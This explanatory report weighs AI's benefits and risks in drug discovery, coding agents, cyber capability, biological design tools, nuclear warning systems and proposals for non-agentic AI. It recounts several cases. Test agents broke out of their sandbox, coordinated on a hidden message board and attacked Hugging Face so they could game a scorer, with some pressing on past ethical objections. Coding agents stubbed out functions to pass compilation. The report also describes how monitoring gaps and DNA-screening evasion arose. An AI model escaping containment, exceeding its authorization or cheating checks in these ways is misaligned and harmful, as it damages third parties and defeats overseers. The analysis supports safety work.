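Specialised AI has made protein structures much easier to obtain and has probably shortened the search for some drugs by a year or more. It may also have helped produce a very good psoriasis pill. Neither specialised nor general AI has yet been shown to make drugs more likely to work, and there is no sign that either has affected death rates. General AI's best results in biology are even further from being used in patients.

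Better evidence on success rates will take time. If specialised AI raised the share of drugs that pass Phase 2 from 33% to 50%, researchers would need Phase 2 results for about 60 AI-discovered drugs to have a good chance of telling the improvement from luck. Estimating how many major discoveries would require a virtual biologist is even harder, because no one has built one to compare with human scientists who use specialised tools.

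## Software agents: one skill behind the revenue and the break-ins

General AI has come further in software than in medicine, partly because a programmer can often see within seconds whether a program runs. In 2026, companies were paying heavily for AI agents that write code, and agents with the same skills broke into the computers of a company unrelated to their task. No other recent case is better evidence that a benefit and a danger can come from the same source.

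A *coding agent* is a language model with tools for editing files and running programs. If someone asks it to fix a crash, it reads the code, makes a change, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again until the program works. A chatbot without these tools can write the same code, but a person has to run it and report what went wrong. Persistence matters because first attempts at a program usually fail, and an agent that can work for hours needs a person's attention less often.

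### What customers get for their money

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software and is downloaded over 22 million times a month. He wanted to translate its 535,496 lines of code into Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been making Bun crash. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), he estimates that this would have taken three engineers a year. In May 2026, Claude agents did it in 11 days for about $165,000, with one engineer supervising. Up to 64 agents worked at once. For each agent that wrote code, at least two others looked for mistakes in its code.

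The new version fixed 128 bugs and introduced 19 known ones, which the team has since repaired. Willison (2026) independently confirmed that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, now runs on it. However, Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner. The task also suited AI unusually well, because the old code showed what each part should do and more than a million automated checks caught mistakes. Sumner says his team would never have spent a year on the rewrite, so the benefit was a project that would not otherwise have happened.

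A study of ordinary work at one company found a smaller gain. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study measured output in *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program's code. By April 2026, the average active developer was making 44.3 a month, up from 21.2. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute a 46% increase to AI. Two stricter methods gave average effects of adopting AI of about 14% and 18%, and neither result clearly rules out chance. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use, but they also regard the company as a best case, because it paid for unlimited use of AI tools.

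The same company shows why AI revenue can grow much faster than the benefit to customers. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Some of that money probably replaced spending on Cursor, a rival tool the company dropped. Even so, the company ended up paying far more in AI fees for each code change.

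More code does not necessarily mean more finished software, either. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of using all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

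| What developers produce | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to weak links, since people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. In four app marketplaces, they found more new apps but no increase in the apps' total use during their first three months. Their data leave out most software that companies build for internal use and so may miss a large part of the benefit.

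### How quickly the same skill improves at attack

Attackers usually have to find a fault in a program to break into a computer, and finding the fault is also the first step in repairing it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models find such faults. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then calculates the longest tasks a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, those were tasks that would take an expert 16 minutes.

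AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since done better than either trend predicted. Using METR's data, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software tasks. At these rates, the length of tasks AI could complete was growing nearly sixfold each year for cyber and about sevenfold for software.

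Two unrelated skills could also improve at similar rates, because developers keep building better models. The cyber estimates are uncertain, since only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more. But the results fit the view that progress in programming brings progress in hacking.

AISI has since run a much harder test, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). The two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run for the better of the two took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

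The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautions that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

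Attackers may benefit more from this skill than software companies do, because a break-in avoids some of the weak links, such as getting a colleague's approval and finding customers. Attackers face others, such as staying hidden and turning access into money or damage, and AISI's tests provide little evidence about those. A stolen password file is also far from a catastrophe, which would require an attack on something like a power grid or a virology lab, or agents that people could no longer stop.

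### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some may have had no solution. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server, and then a way onto the internet.

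From there they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security alerts did not lead to an investigation until 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code at Hugging Face. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

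*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation of the agents by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. Within four hours, agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks. But they had read a published description of ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would reject codes obtained by cheating. In their written reasoning, the agents' most common reason for the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it.

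OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the attack gained the agents nothing. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents called the attack unethical and declined to take part. Another wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but carried on after a second agent posted "GO" on the message board.

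The outside investigators were unpaid and saw about 1,300 transcripts. But OpenAI set the dates they examined, and the agreement excluded the question of whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. Most of the evidence about causes therefore comes from OpenAI.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic's agents have also escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

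### The abilities behind both

The Bun rewrite and the Hugging Face attack used largely the same abilities.

| Ability | Rewriting Bun | Attacking Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in code | Agents caught memory errors that the compiler had accepted | Agents found security flaws that the software's makers had not known about |
| Persisting through obstacles | Agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors | Agents kept trying for days on tasks that may have been impossible |
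| Dividing up the work | 64 agents worked on separate parts | Some agents looked for flaws, others for passwords, and others coordinated |

Developers would find it hard to remove any of these abilities without making the product much less useful, because an agent has to recognise a dangerous memory error to repair it, and has to keep working past the first obstacle to finish a long task.

Bun's agents also cheated. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. He noticed and changed the instructions, and the problem stopped within hours. OpenAI also had an early warning in late May, when one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. But the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant the team's discovery was.

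Several of OpenAI's own choices contributed to the break-in:

- The agents' isolated environments could reach an internal server that was itself connected to the internet.
- In a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly looked for ways to cheat, and the scoring rewarded them for it.
- The tests included tasks that no model had ever solved, and the models had not learned to stop when a task seemed impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board.
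- OpenAI left out safeguards that it uses in its products. In a later experiment, the setup and instructions used in ChatGPT made attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer.
- OpenAI was not running its usual automated monitoring of the agents' reasoning. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in.

This list suggests that OpenAI could have prevented much of the danger without making its models worse programmers. But the company has an interest in showing that the problem is fixable, and it tested its remedies after the incident. It had also used what it learned to improve its monitoring, so the result doesn't show how well the monitors would catch a different kind of misbehaviour.

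A hundredfold reduction may not be enough either. Suppose that one agent in 1,000 would attack something it shouldn't, and that safeguards reduce this to one in 100,000. A company that runs a million agents a day would still have ten attacks a day to catch.

The isolated environment is more worrying because OpenAI had tested it and believed it was secure, yet the agents escaped by finding flaws that nobody knew about. As coding agents become more skilled, they also get better at defeating the barriers around them, so those barriers have to improve as fast as the agents do. Drug-design models differ because getting better at designing drugs doesn't help them escape a laboratory.

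Better training and monitoring also do much less to prevent deliberate misuse. The Hugging Face agents attacked because of a mistaken assumption about a test, and OpenAI can try to train that behaviour away. A criminal or a hostile government would tell an agent to attack, and AISI's models broke into the simulated network when assigned to do so. Companies can withhold their models' best hacking abilities from most customers, but other developers soon publish models that anyone can run. AISI found that these open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks through most of 2025, and that the gap has since narrowed.

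### Using the skill for defence

Apart from its commercial value, the main argument for keeping the skill is that defenders need it too. After the Bun rewrite, Sumner's team completed 11 rounds of AI security review and fixed the problems found. The team also set up a program that feeds Bun unusual inputs around the clock. When something breaks, Claude proposes a repair, about 15 so far, and a person reviews it. The move to Rust also prevents many memory errors, which attackers often exploit, although the compiler doesn't fully protect about 4% of the new code.

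Bun is one well-tested project with an active team, and its owner sells the AI. There is less evidence about defence across many organisations. AISI says defenders using recent models have reported significant advances in finding flaws, but these reports don't measure how many attacks they have prevented.

Finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix. Those steps include the human stages that limited the gain in Demirer and colleagues' study, where code grew 17-fold but releases grew by only 30%. Old software may be the hardest to fix. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer projects but by only about 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Haigh advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, and to disconnect old systems they can't repair or monitor.

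Attackers could therefore gain more than defenders at first, even if both have equally good AI. But defenders can inspect their own code before they release it, and a single repair can protect every user who installs it, so in the long run software could become much safer than it is now.

### What would show that the danger can be reduced

OpenAI's hundredfold result shows fewer attacks, but not how much useful work the agents still did. Both are needed to judge whether the safeguards separate the benefit from the danger. A better experiment would give the same agents a mixture of ordinary and impossible programming jobs, with and without the safeguards. If the agents finished nearly as many ordinary jobs with the safeguards as without them, and stopped safely on the impossible ones, the safeguards would be removing the danger with little loss of useful work. Outsiders would have to run the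 experiment, using tricks that the monitors' designers had not seen.

A similar experiment could test defence against misuse. AISI says it plans to add active defenders to its simulated networks. If defenders with the same AI could reliably stop an attack that succeeds on an undefended network, wide access to the skill would be less dangerous. Outside the laboratory, researchers should measure whether organisations install patches before attackers can exploit the flaws.

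Companies would also have to maintain the safeguards after the memory of July fades. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed 89% of pull requests before the AI drive and 68% by the end, because pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. Automated reviews took over much of the work, and the share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise. Returning to 89% would require people to review about 31% more pull requests, and each reviewer already handles twice as many as before. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. With such records, outsiders could see whether incidents per million agent tasks were falling, or whether companies were reducing supervision faster than their agents were becoming safer.

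## Biological design tools: catastrophic risk in specialised systems

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were general AI systems. Narrow systems can be dangerous too. A small drug company has shown how easily a program built to find medicines can be used to search for poisons instead.

### A drug-design program with its objective reversed

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company, designs drugs with a program called MegaSyn, which proposes molecules and scores them using models that predict their effects in the body. Normally a molecule gains points if it is predicted to act on the disease and loses points if it is predicted to be toxic. In 2021 a Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical weapons invited the company to a conference to discuss how people could misuse such software. To prepare, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues made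 the program reward toxicity instead of penalising it.

In less than six hours, the model proposed 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. These included the nerve agent VX, a few milligrams of which can kill a person, and other known chemical weapons, although the training data contained no such agents. Many of the new molecules were predicted to be more toxic than VX. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the work required only open data, a bit of programming and a 2015 Mac. The team withheld details of its method when it published the result in 2022, and Ekins recalls in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the editor and reviewers then cut more.

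The experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design program, but not that the new molecules would work as weapons because, as *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out, nobody made or tested any of them. Their toxicity is a prediction, and the highest predictions in a large pool tend to be overestimates. An attacker would also have to work out how to make the molecules. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) note in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* that older chemical weapons don't present that problem, so new designs would add little for most attackers.

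Even a very toxic new molecule would be unlikely to kill millions of people. The Aum Shinrikyo cult made the nerve agent sarin without AI and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. A chemical weapon harms only the people it reaches, so killing millions would take an enormous quantity, whereas a virus replicates. This is why the greatest concern about narrow AI in science is biology.

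### Viruses designed by a genome model

A *biological design tool* is an AI model trained on biological data that proposes or predicts molecules, proteins or genomes. Two of the best known, Evo 1 and Evo 2, resemble the language models behind chatbots but are trained on DNA. They learn to predict the next letter of a genetic sequence, which lets them write new sequences one letter at a time. Evo 2 was trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026).

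In August 2026, the journal Science published the first complete virus genomes designed this way. The viruses are *bacteriophages*, or phages, which infect bacteria and not people. Brian Hie of Stanford University and his colleagues started from ΦX174, a well-studied phage that infects the bacterium E. coli, and trained the models further on about 14,000 genomes from its family. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that they built 285 of the resulting designs, of which 16 produced working phages.

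A mixture of the new phages killed E. coli that had become resistant to ΦX174. CAS, a publisher of scientific information, reports that a comparable mixture of natural phages could not. Drug-resistant infections kill more than 35,000 people a year in the United States, so better phage treatments could be valuable. Nobody has yet tested these phages in patients.

People disagree about how new the viruses are. *Scientists design AI viruses unknown in nature* (Financial Express) reports that some had 67 to 392 mutations that the closest natural strain lacks. The ΦX174 genome has 5,386 letters, so these designs changed roughly 1% to 7% of it. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026) compares the method to training a language model on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, and then prompting it with that poem's opening line. On this view, the model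 mostly reproduced a virus from its training data.

That is a fair objection to the claim that AI can now invent viruses from scratch, but it is less reassuring about the danger. The changes were enough to overcome the bacteria's resistance, and small changes to a virus that infects people could matter too. Despite doubting the achievement, eukaryote also wants this line of research to stop.

### Leaving the dangerous data out

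Evo 2's developers tried to separate the benefit from the danger by excluding viruses that infect *eukaryotes*, the group that includes people, other animals and plants, from the model's training data. This worked, at least at first. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* reports that the model did poorly when its developers tested it on proteins from viruses that infect people.

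Excluding this data did little harm to the phage project, because the data on phages remained, but it does affect other researchers. A scientist who wants to know how a mutation would affect a human virus, perhaps to design a vaccine, probably gets worse predictions from Evo 2 than from a model trained on all the data.

The exclusion may also be reversible. Evo 2's developers have published its weights, code and training resources, according to The Microbiologist. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University call the exclusion "commendable" but warn that further training could partly undo it. How easily and to what degree "are open questions", they write in a commentary quoted in Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried*.

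As with other kinds of spillover, the exclusion protects people only if it is hard to undo. Otherwise it would mainly hinder vaccine researchers. A test of the exclusion should therefore measure the time, money and expertise needed to undo it, and whether the restored predictions are accurate enough to be useful.

Even strong data exclusion would not stop everyone. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, which considers the same approach for chemistry, distinguishes between ordinary people, small committed groups and states, and warns that states may be able to rebuild the missing data and models.

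### Why vaccine designers and attackers want the same predictions

Some biological design tools predict which mutations would help a virus escape the immune system. A vaccine designer can use these predictions to prepare for variants that have not appeared yet, and an attacker could use them to choose a more dangerous variant. Both users would run the same query and want the same result, whereas Urbina's team had to reverse an objective in a drug-design program to get poisons from it.

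The models also save the same amount of time for beneficial and harmful research. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* explains that finding out what a mutation does to a virus used to require animal experiments, but models can increasingly predict the result. A developer can't remove the dangerous prediction and keep the useful one, because they are the same prediction. The only ways to separate the uses are to control who has the model or what people can do with its output.

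Not every tool raises this problem. The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading biological tools. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 "red" (high concern) and 15 "amber" (needs a closer look), leaving about half in neither group. But eight of the 13 red tools are fully open source, so anyone can already copy them.

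A broader survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards, but many tools do harmless work, such as checking data quality, and don't need them. The eight open tools of high concern are more worrying than that low percentage. These ratings go out of date quickly, and RAND is building a continuously updated version that will warn governments about new tools.

### From a design to a weapon

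Before a genome in a file can infect anyone, someone has to obtain materials, turn the sequence into physical DNA or RNA and get a working virus from it. They also have to test whether the virus does what the model predicted. The phage project shows how hard this is even in good conditions. Experts in a well-equipped laboratory, working with a tiny, thoroughly studied virus that grows in ordinary bacteria, still failed with 17 of 18 designs.

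CAS says that as genomes get longer, the number of designs researchers must build and test rises much faster than the computation required. The genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 is more than five times as long as that of ΦX174. An attacker would also struggle to learn how a new virus spreads among people, because this can't be fully determined in a laboratory.

These obstacles are much lower for experts rebuilding a known virus. Brackmann and colleagues describe a Swiss laboratory that had a working copy of the COVID-19 virus 33 days after the virus's genetic sequence became public. The laboratory wanted to help the response to the pandemic, but its speed shows that laboratory work is mainly an obstacle for people without training and equipment.

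Most laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, many of which screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening software traditionally looks for close matches to known threats. AI can defeat that method by redesigning a protein so that its sequence looks different while its shape, and perhaps its function, stays the same.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested how serious this weakness was. The researchers used AI to produce altered versions of proteins of concern and ran them through the companies' screening software, which missed thousands. They then worked with the software's makers to repair it. GlobalSpec reports that in a second trial the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. Two members of the team had described the problem in a technical report in October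 2023, two years before Science published the results, so the makers had time to act before the weakness became widely known.

The study used only computer predictions, so nobody knows how many of the altered proteins would have worked. The thousands that got through and the 3% that the repaired software missed probably both included some harmless proteins. But the repair depended on researchers finding the weakness before an attacker did, and better design tools may require further repairs.

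Screening is also more effective if companies report suspicious orders as well as refusing them. An attacker who is only refused can try again, but if companies report him, a 97% detection rate means that his first attempt would very probably expose him. Screening can't catch orders placed with companies that don't use it, and Inglesby and Hanke want the law to require it rather than leave it to the companies.

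### Whether chatbots help novices in the laboratory

A question-answering system could lower the other barrier, a lack of laboratory skill, by coaching novices. It would not need to take any actions, so a rule that allowed only tool AI would permit it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such coaching helps.

The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The chatbots ran without the filters that normally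 block dangerous biology questions.

| | Chatbots and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing human cells, one of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The chatbots made no significant difference to the trial's main measure, completion of all three core tasks. The gap in growing cells could also be due to chance, though the chatbot group succeeded about six days sooner. Chatbot users also got further through the steps of most tasks. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that chatbots made success at a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a video, unlike a written answer, can show how to handle cells.

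So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them. With the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and never asked anyone to carry out the whole process. In other ways, the trial may have understated the danger. Participants had only four hours of training in using chatbots, and models have improved greatly since August 2025. The trial also left out trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial and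 advised on its design but had no authority over the design.

The result shows that a high score on a written biology test is poor evidence of how much a chatbot would help a beginner in the laboratory. Showing that current chatbots are safe would still require repeating the trial with 2026 models and with participants who already know some biology.

### Nuclear warning and autonomous weapons

Some military AI is as narrow as a mammogram reader, but an error could contribute to a nuclear war. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false. A modern image-reading program might do the same job of analysing sensor data and reporting attacks, though the Soviet system was not AI in the modern sense.

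Better software could make such mistakes rarer and give leaders more time to think. But real attacks are so rare that most alarms would still be false. If a real attack came once in 1,000 years and an excellent system raised a false alarm once every 20 years, there would be 50 false alarms for each real one. Developers also have no recordings of real nuclear attacks to train the system on. And a system that is nearly always right about everyday events may be harder to overrule when it is wrong. Radiologists made many more mistakes when they received wrong advice that they believed came from AI, and they had far longer to think than an officer would have with missiles apparently 30 minutes away.

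Keeping AI out of the decision to launch would remove the most direct danger and sacrifice little, since AI could still help analyse the data. The people deciding could still trust a false report. Requiring confirmation from a second, independent kind of sensor would reduce that risk but delay the decision by some minutes.

A narrow system could also make war more likely even if it worked as intended. If one country's AI became very good at finding another's missile submarines, the second country might fear losing its ability to retaliate. In a crisis, it would then have a reason to strike first.

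*Autonomous weapons* select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. This independence is useful to militaries because the weapons keep working when an enemy jams their radio link, and one operator can direct many of them. It is also dangerous, because the need for human operators has always limited how many people a small group can kill, and autonomous weapons would loosen that limit. Still, killing a million people with small drones would take at least hundreds of thousands of them. Drones don't multiply by themselves as a virus does, and other governments can see the factories needed to build that many.

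These systems can all cause harm without having aims of their own. If AI never pursued its own aims, the main route to loss of control would disappear, but a terrorist could still ask a chatbot for help, an officer could still believe a false alarm, and a frightened government could still attack first. A ban on AI that takes actions would also rule out autonomous weapons, but it wouldn't cover the genome model, the chatbot or the warning system, because they only produce information for people to act on.

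### Whether narrow systems are easier to contain

Access to biological design tools is easier to control than access to general AI because few people need them. The developer of a tool that predicts how viruses escape immunity could reasonably ask for a user's name, employer and purpose, while a chatbot company can't ask hundreds of millions of users why they want help with each task. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes this kind of *managed access*, with stricter checks for riskier tools. If only the 13 red tools need such checks, the checks would rarely affect most biologists.

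OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme already gives selected developers and government partners access to advanced biology models for work such as pandemic preparation. In *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026), Benjamin Trump, Cindy Groff-Vindman and Christopher Cummings support holding back risky models while defenders prepare, but worry about who counts as a defender. The relevant experts work in hospitals, universities and public-health laboratories across many countries. A short list of trusted partners would exclude many of them, including scientists in the places most likely to suffer an outbreak.

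However, managed access works only for tools that developers have not already released openly, and nobody can recall the eight open tools on RAND's red list. Many of these tools come from universities, where publishing code is normal and often a condition of funding. Some are small enough to run on cheap equipment, as MegaSyn did on an old Mac, so governments can't detect them by tracking large data centres.

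Containment therefore works differently for old and new tools. For those already public, the remaining controls are physical: DNA screening, checks on materials, and vaccines and surveillance good enough to make an attack less likely to succeed. These controls work against any design, whichever model produced it. A newer RAND report recommends nine measures that combine them with limits on access to tools and data, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). The report treats preparation for outbreaks as deterrence, since an attacker has less to gain if the disease won't spread far.

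New biological design tools could be easier to contain than general AI, provided developers decide who gets access before they publish. Restricting the training data may be the best place to start, because copying a finished model takes minutes, but measuring how thousands of mutations change a dangerous virus takes skilled people and a secure laboratory. If the few laboratories that can make these measurements shared them only with approved users, most attackers could not train an equivalent model. However, this would make research slower and less open on the viruses that vaccine designers most need to understand.

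General AI may weaken even this advantage. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) examines agents that plan research and run specialised biological tools themselves, much as Claude did when it designed protein binders. Until recently, using these tools required training, so few people could do it. An agent that supplies that expertise would let many more people use every open tool, including those developers published on the assumption that only experts could run them.

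## Proposals to build AI that answers but does not act

If people lose control of AI only when it can act, developers might remove the risk of losing control by building systems that answer questions and leave any action to people. People could still misuse these systems, as they can misuse the genome models.

Karnofsky proposed building AI that answers but does not act in a 2012 essay, which Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) quotes at length. He described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then displays the result, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can separate these two steps in nearly all existing software, so he expected general AI to work as a tool too.

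In 2019 Drexler proposed an economic version of the idea, called Comprehensive AI Services. He pictured many specialised services, including some that develop new services, which together could do whatever a general agent could. He thought specialised tools would win in the market despite the advantages of agents. In a later passage, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he made clear that he was not dismissing the dangers of agents.

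Both men were largely predicting what developers would build. Developers have since built general agents, so newer proposals have to explain how to stop these agents or make them safe.

### Aguirre's line between tools and AGI

Aguirre would let developers build systems that are strong in one or two of autonomy, generality and intelligence, but not in all three. The table gives examples from *Keep the Future Human*.

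| Strong in | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A bot that bids in auctions | Allowed, with light oversight |
| Generality | A small language model | Allowed, with light oversight |
| Intelligence | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | Allowed, with light oversight |
| Two of the three | An "oracle" that answers hard questions on any subject | Allowed, with major efforts to manage the risk |
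| All three | AGI | Barred until developers can guarantee that it is safe |

Aguirre argues that a tool that acts on its own would also need a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. He hopes mathematical proofs will eventually supply such guarantees, for example by showing that a person can always switch the system off. At present, proofs work only for short programs and simple properties.

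Governments would enforce the line mainly by controlling computing power. Companies would report how much computation they use. The law would cap the computation used to train a model, which limits how capable it can become, and the computation used to run it, which limits how fast it can work. Security features in the chips could enforce both caps. Aguirre considers this practical because only a few companies make the specialised hardware.

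Developers of systems that combine all three properties would also face *strict liability*, which means paying for any harm their systems cause even if the developers took reasonable care. Developers of more limited systems would be exempt, which would give companies a reason to avoid combining all three.

However, computing power is only a rough measure of danger. The amount of computation a system uses doesn't show whether it is autonomous, because the software that turns a chatbot into an agent needs very little. A cap would also weaken over time unless regulators kept lowering it. Aguirre expects companies under a cap to concentrate on making smaller models better, which could let a permitted model match a forbidden one. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, after ten years the cap would allow models as capable as ones that would need about 1,000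 times the capped amount today.

Aguirre says tools could still provide almost everything people want from AI, including faster medical research, better education and a large AI industry. If AGI offers something more, he argues, people can wait until it is safe, and "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". That is accurate only if the delay is fairly short. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people, or roughly 8% of the world's population, would die in ten years, and about 30% would die in 40 years, though AGI would have saved only some of them.

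He is also confident about managing tools only while they remain comparable to the best systems of March 2025, when he was writing. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grew about tenfold between March 2025 and the Hugging Face break-in.

### How a Scientist AI would learn

Bengio wants to build AI that is general and intelligent but has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A *world model* generates theories that could explain the data, and an *inference machine* uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system could help scientists with their research, check the planned actions of other AI systems, and help researchers design superintelligence more safely.

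Today's language models first learn to predict human text and then receive rewards for answers that people like. Bengio and his colleagues think both steps can create unintended goals. A model trained to imitate people may also imitate their drive to survive, and one rewarded for approval may learn to flatter or deceive.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training the system differently. They would first rewrite the training data to separate facts from claims. For example, a press release's statement that "the drug works" would become "the company said its drug works". The system would then use all the evidence to estimate the probability that the drug works.

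For example, suppose a drug has an even chance of working and its maker would praise it either way. The maker's press release is then no evidence either way, and the probability that the drug works stays at 50%. Suppose an independent trial then reports success. If such trials report success for 80% of drugs that work and 10% of drugs that don't, the probability rises to 89%. A model that only imitated text might repeat the company's claim because so many documents contain it.

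The other change is *consequence invariance*, which means that training rewards the system for explaining a fixed set of data, and never for what happens after people read its answers. An election forecast, for example, can influence voters. If training rewarded forecasts that came true after publication, a system could learn to publish the ones that swayed the result. Training on fixed data would not reward this, though the system could still predict how voters would react to a forecast.

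An example in the 2026 paper shows that this condition rules out many hidden goals, but not all of them. In the example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the system's published forecast affects the odds. A consequence-invariant system can't steer the number towards +10, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −10. But it could still steer the number towards zero, which is midway between them.

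### The guardrail and the argument for safety

LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, wants to use it first as a guardrail on AI agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would predict the chance of a specified harm with and without the action, and block the action if it raised that chance too much. The system would check its own answers in the same way.

Suppose designers block any action that raises the odds of a disaster by 5% or more. An action that doubled the odds from one in a million to two in a million would be blocked. But 100 actions that each raised the odds by 4% could be allowed, and together they would multiply the odds by about 50. Bengio and colleagues therefore judge whether a system is dangerous by the total risk it adds over its whole period of use, in addition to setting a limit for each answer. People would still have to specify which harms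 to predict, which the paper calls a very difficult question.

The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If all possible predictors are grouped by how well they score in training, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins. *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

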